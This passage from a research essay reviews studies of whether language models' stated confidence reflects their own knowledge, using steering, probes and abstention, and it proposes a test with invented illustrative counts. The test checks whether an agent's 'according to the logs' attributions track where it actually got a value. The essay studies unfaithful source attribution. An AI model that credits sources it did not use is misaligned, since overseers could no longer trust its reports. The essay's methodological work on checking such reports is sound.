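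That is evidence against a simple surface rule, but it isn't strong. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.11, where 1 means perfect prediction. The study also reduced wording and topic to ten numbers per question, so it could easily have missed something like the rarity of a name.

The same study then steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering towards high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

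However, the researchers derived the steering vector from prompts that offered the option to abstain. They contrasted questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the vector partly represents the choice between answering and abstaining. The analysis has the same problem, because its measure of changed confidence includes the change in the probability of abstaining. Since Gemma picks the most likely option, that measure nearly determines whether it abstains. The experiment shows that the vector controls abstention, but not that the model first assesses its confidence and then acts on it.

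In June 2026, Kumaran studied stated confidence more directly. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that another decision would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it or to replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the earlier rating predicted the decision with how well it predicted correctness:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

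Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the average gap was +0.16. For confidence based on token probabilities, the average gap was not reliably different from zero.

Ratings that predict a model's decision to abstain better than they predict correctness may still be only estimates of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating was below 70%, the rating would predict the decision perfectly, even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance (AUROC 0.49). Ratings therefore seem to also reflect the model's willingness to stand by an answer, provided that token probabilities capture most of the evidence that the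 answer is right.

A surface rule could still explain part of this, because a model might give low ratings and abstain for the same reason, such as a rare name in the question. But a probe on Gemma 4 31B, applied before the model had seen any option to abstain, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question and 0.94 just after the answer. Most of the signal therefore depends on the answer as well as the question, which limits how much a rule about the question could explain. The model could still be following a rule about what the answer looks like.

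Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. He didn't run this version of the test on Gemma 3, where the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate cleanly.

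In both studies, stated confidence helps predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities. In the 2026 abstention study with ratings, what stated confidence adds beyond token probabilities has little to do with correctness. Such a rating could be fairly faithful to how firmly the model holds its answer and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

### Separating difficulty from a model's own knowledge

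Question difficulty is the hardest surface cue to rule out, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, controlled for this by looking at questions on which models disagree. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question.

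Across all questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. This isn't surprising, because two models were both right or both wrong, on average, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on these factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage on mathematics.

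The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because the selection of questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed points to the wrong prediction. But selection alone can't explain the result, because the same procedure produced no advantage in mathematics. The study provides reasonable evidence that models have some private information about which facts they know. It tested only activations, though, so a model could have this information and still hedge according to how hard the question looks.

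Researchers could test hedges the same way, using questions that one model answers consistently and another doesn't, and an equal number with the roles reversed. If both models hedge on the same questions, they are probably responding to general difficulty. If each model hedges mainly on the questions it answers inconsistently, general difficulty can't explain the hedging.

Tests of self-reports also need a comparison with a classifier that sees only the input. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 labelled examples and asked them to predict how strongly their activations favoured a learned fact or a contradicting text. Llama 3 70B was 46% and 54% accurate on the two versions of the task, each with three possible answers. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers only on the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and these were 50% and 55% accurate.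 The comparison is uneven because the classifiers had many more training examples than the model had in its prompt. Still, it shows that a model could succeed at this task without using its activations about the conflict.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models could report a property of their activations that was unrelated to the meaning of the text. They trained a probe on shuffled labels and asked models to predict its output. Accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. But a model might still be able to report a state that matters for its behaviour, such as doubt, even if it can't report an arbitrary combination of activations.

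### A test for "according to the logs"

The same methods can test whether an agent writes "according to the logs" because it got the failure time from the log. The log is either absent, intact and showing a failure time of 02:14, or altered to show 03:37. In half of the runs, an earlier message from another agent also says that the job failed at 02:14, without mentioning any log.

The score is the rate of the phrase when the log determined the reported time, minus its rate when it didn't:

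$$S = P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{log determined the time}) - P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{log did not})$$

The counts below are again invented, with 100 runs for each of the six combinations. One agent writes the phrase in 90% of runs whenever its prompt contains a log. The other writes it in 90% of runs when the time came from the log and in 5% when it didn't. With neither a log nor a message, each agent guesses in 40 runs and says it doesn't know in the other 60.

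| Log | Earlier message | Time reported | Runs | Did the log determine it? | Phrase, rule-following agent | Phrase, source-tracking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | A guess | 40 | No | 0 | 2 |
| Absent | 02:14 | 02:14 | 100 | No | 0 | 5 |
| Intact | None | 02:14 | 100 | Yes | 90 | 90 |
| Altered | None | 03:37 | 100 | Yes | 90 | 90 |
| Altered | 02:14 | 03:37 | 60 | Yes | 54 | 54 |
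| Altered | 02:14 | 02:14 | 40 | No | 36 | 2 |
| Intact | 02:14 | 02:14 | 100 | Unknown | 90 | 56 |

The last row can't count towards the score because both sources give the same time. In the other rows, the log determined the time in 260 runs and didn't in the remaining 180. The source-tracking agent scores 234/260 − 9/180 = 0.85. The rule-following agent scores 234/260 − 36/180 = 0.70, even though it doesn't track where the time came from. It scores this high because most of those 180 runs had no log.

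The useful comparison keeps the prompt the same. When the log is altered and the message is present, the source-tracking agent still scores 54/60 − 2/40 = 0.85, but the rule-following agent scores 54/60 − 36/40 = 0. With so few runs, the margin of error on the score of 0 is about 12 percentage points, so a real experiment would need more runs and many different jobs and times.

A score near zero in this comparison would show that the phrase depends on whether a log is present, not on whether the agent used it. The changed-date experiment by Abbas and colleagues found roughly this for citations. Such a score would not show whether the agent's activations distinguish the two sources, but a probe could test this.

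An agent could still score high by matching text, which was enough to move some citations in the planting test. The altered log doesn't contain 02:14, so an agent could pass by writing the phrase only when the time it reports appears somewhere in the log. To test for this, researchers could add 02:14 to an irrelevant line, such as the start time of another job. If the agent now credits the log with a time it took from the message, it was matching words. If it doesn't, this shortcut is unlikely, though the agent may use others.

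Word order also affects how to interpret a high score. In "According to the logs, the job failed at 03:37", the opening phrase may lead the agent to copy the time from the log. The phrase would then be accurate and the score high, but the agent would be choosing its source as it wrote rather than reporting one it had already used. Asking for the time first and the source afterwards would separate these possibilities. If the score is high only when the phrase comes first, that would suggest the wording guides the answer.

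Comparing runs in which the agent chose between the log and the message is also unreliable, because whatever influenced that choice may also have influenced the agent's wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by ending the log at 01:50. If the message gives the time as 02:14 and the agent repeats it, the time can't have come from the log, although the prompt still contains a log full of timestamps. Researchers can then compare these runs with runs that have a full log and no message.

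If an agent passed all these versions, its use of the phrase would depend on where it got the time, at least for this kind of task. We could then use the last row of the table, where the sources agree, to estimate how often it took the time from the log. The source-tracking agent wrote the phrase in 56% of those runs, compared with 90% when it was known to have used the log and 5% when it was known to have used the other source. If it words its reports the same way when the sources agree, it took the time from the log in about (0.56 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 60% of those runs.

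Passing the test would not show how the agent identifies the source. The agent could keep a record in its activations from when it copied the time, or it could look back through the prompt and infer where the time came from. Researchers could help distinguish these by patching, which here means taking the activations at the tokens that state the time in a run where the log supplied it, and inserting them into a run where the message supplied it. If the agent then credited the log, with the text unchanged, those activations would carry information about the source that affects its wording. If the agent still credited the message, the record might be at another position, or the agent might be rereading the prompt.
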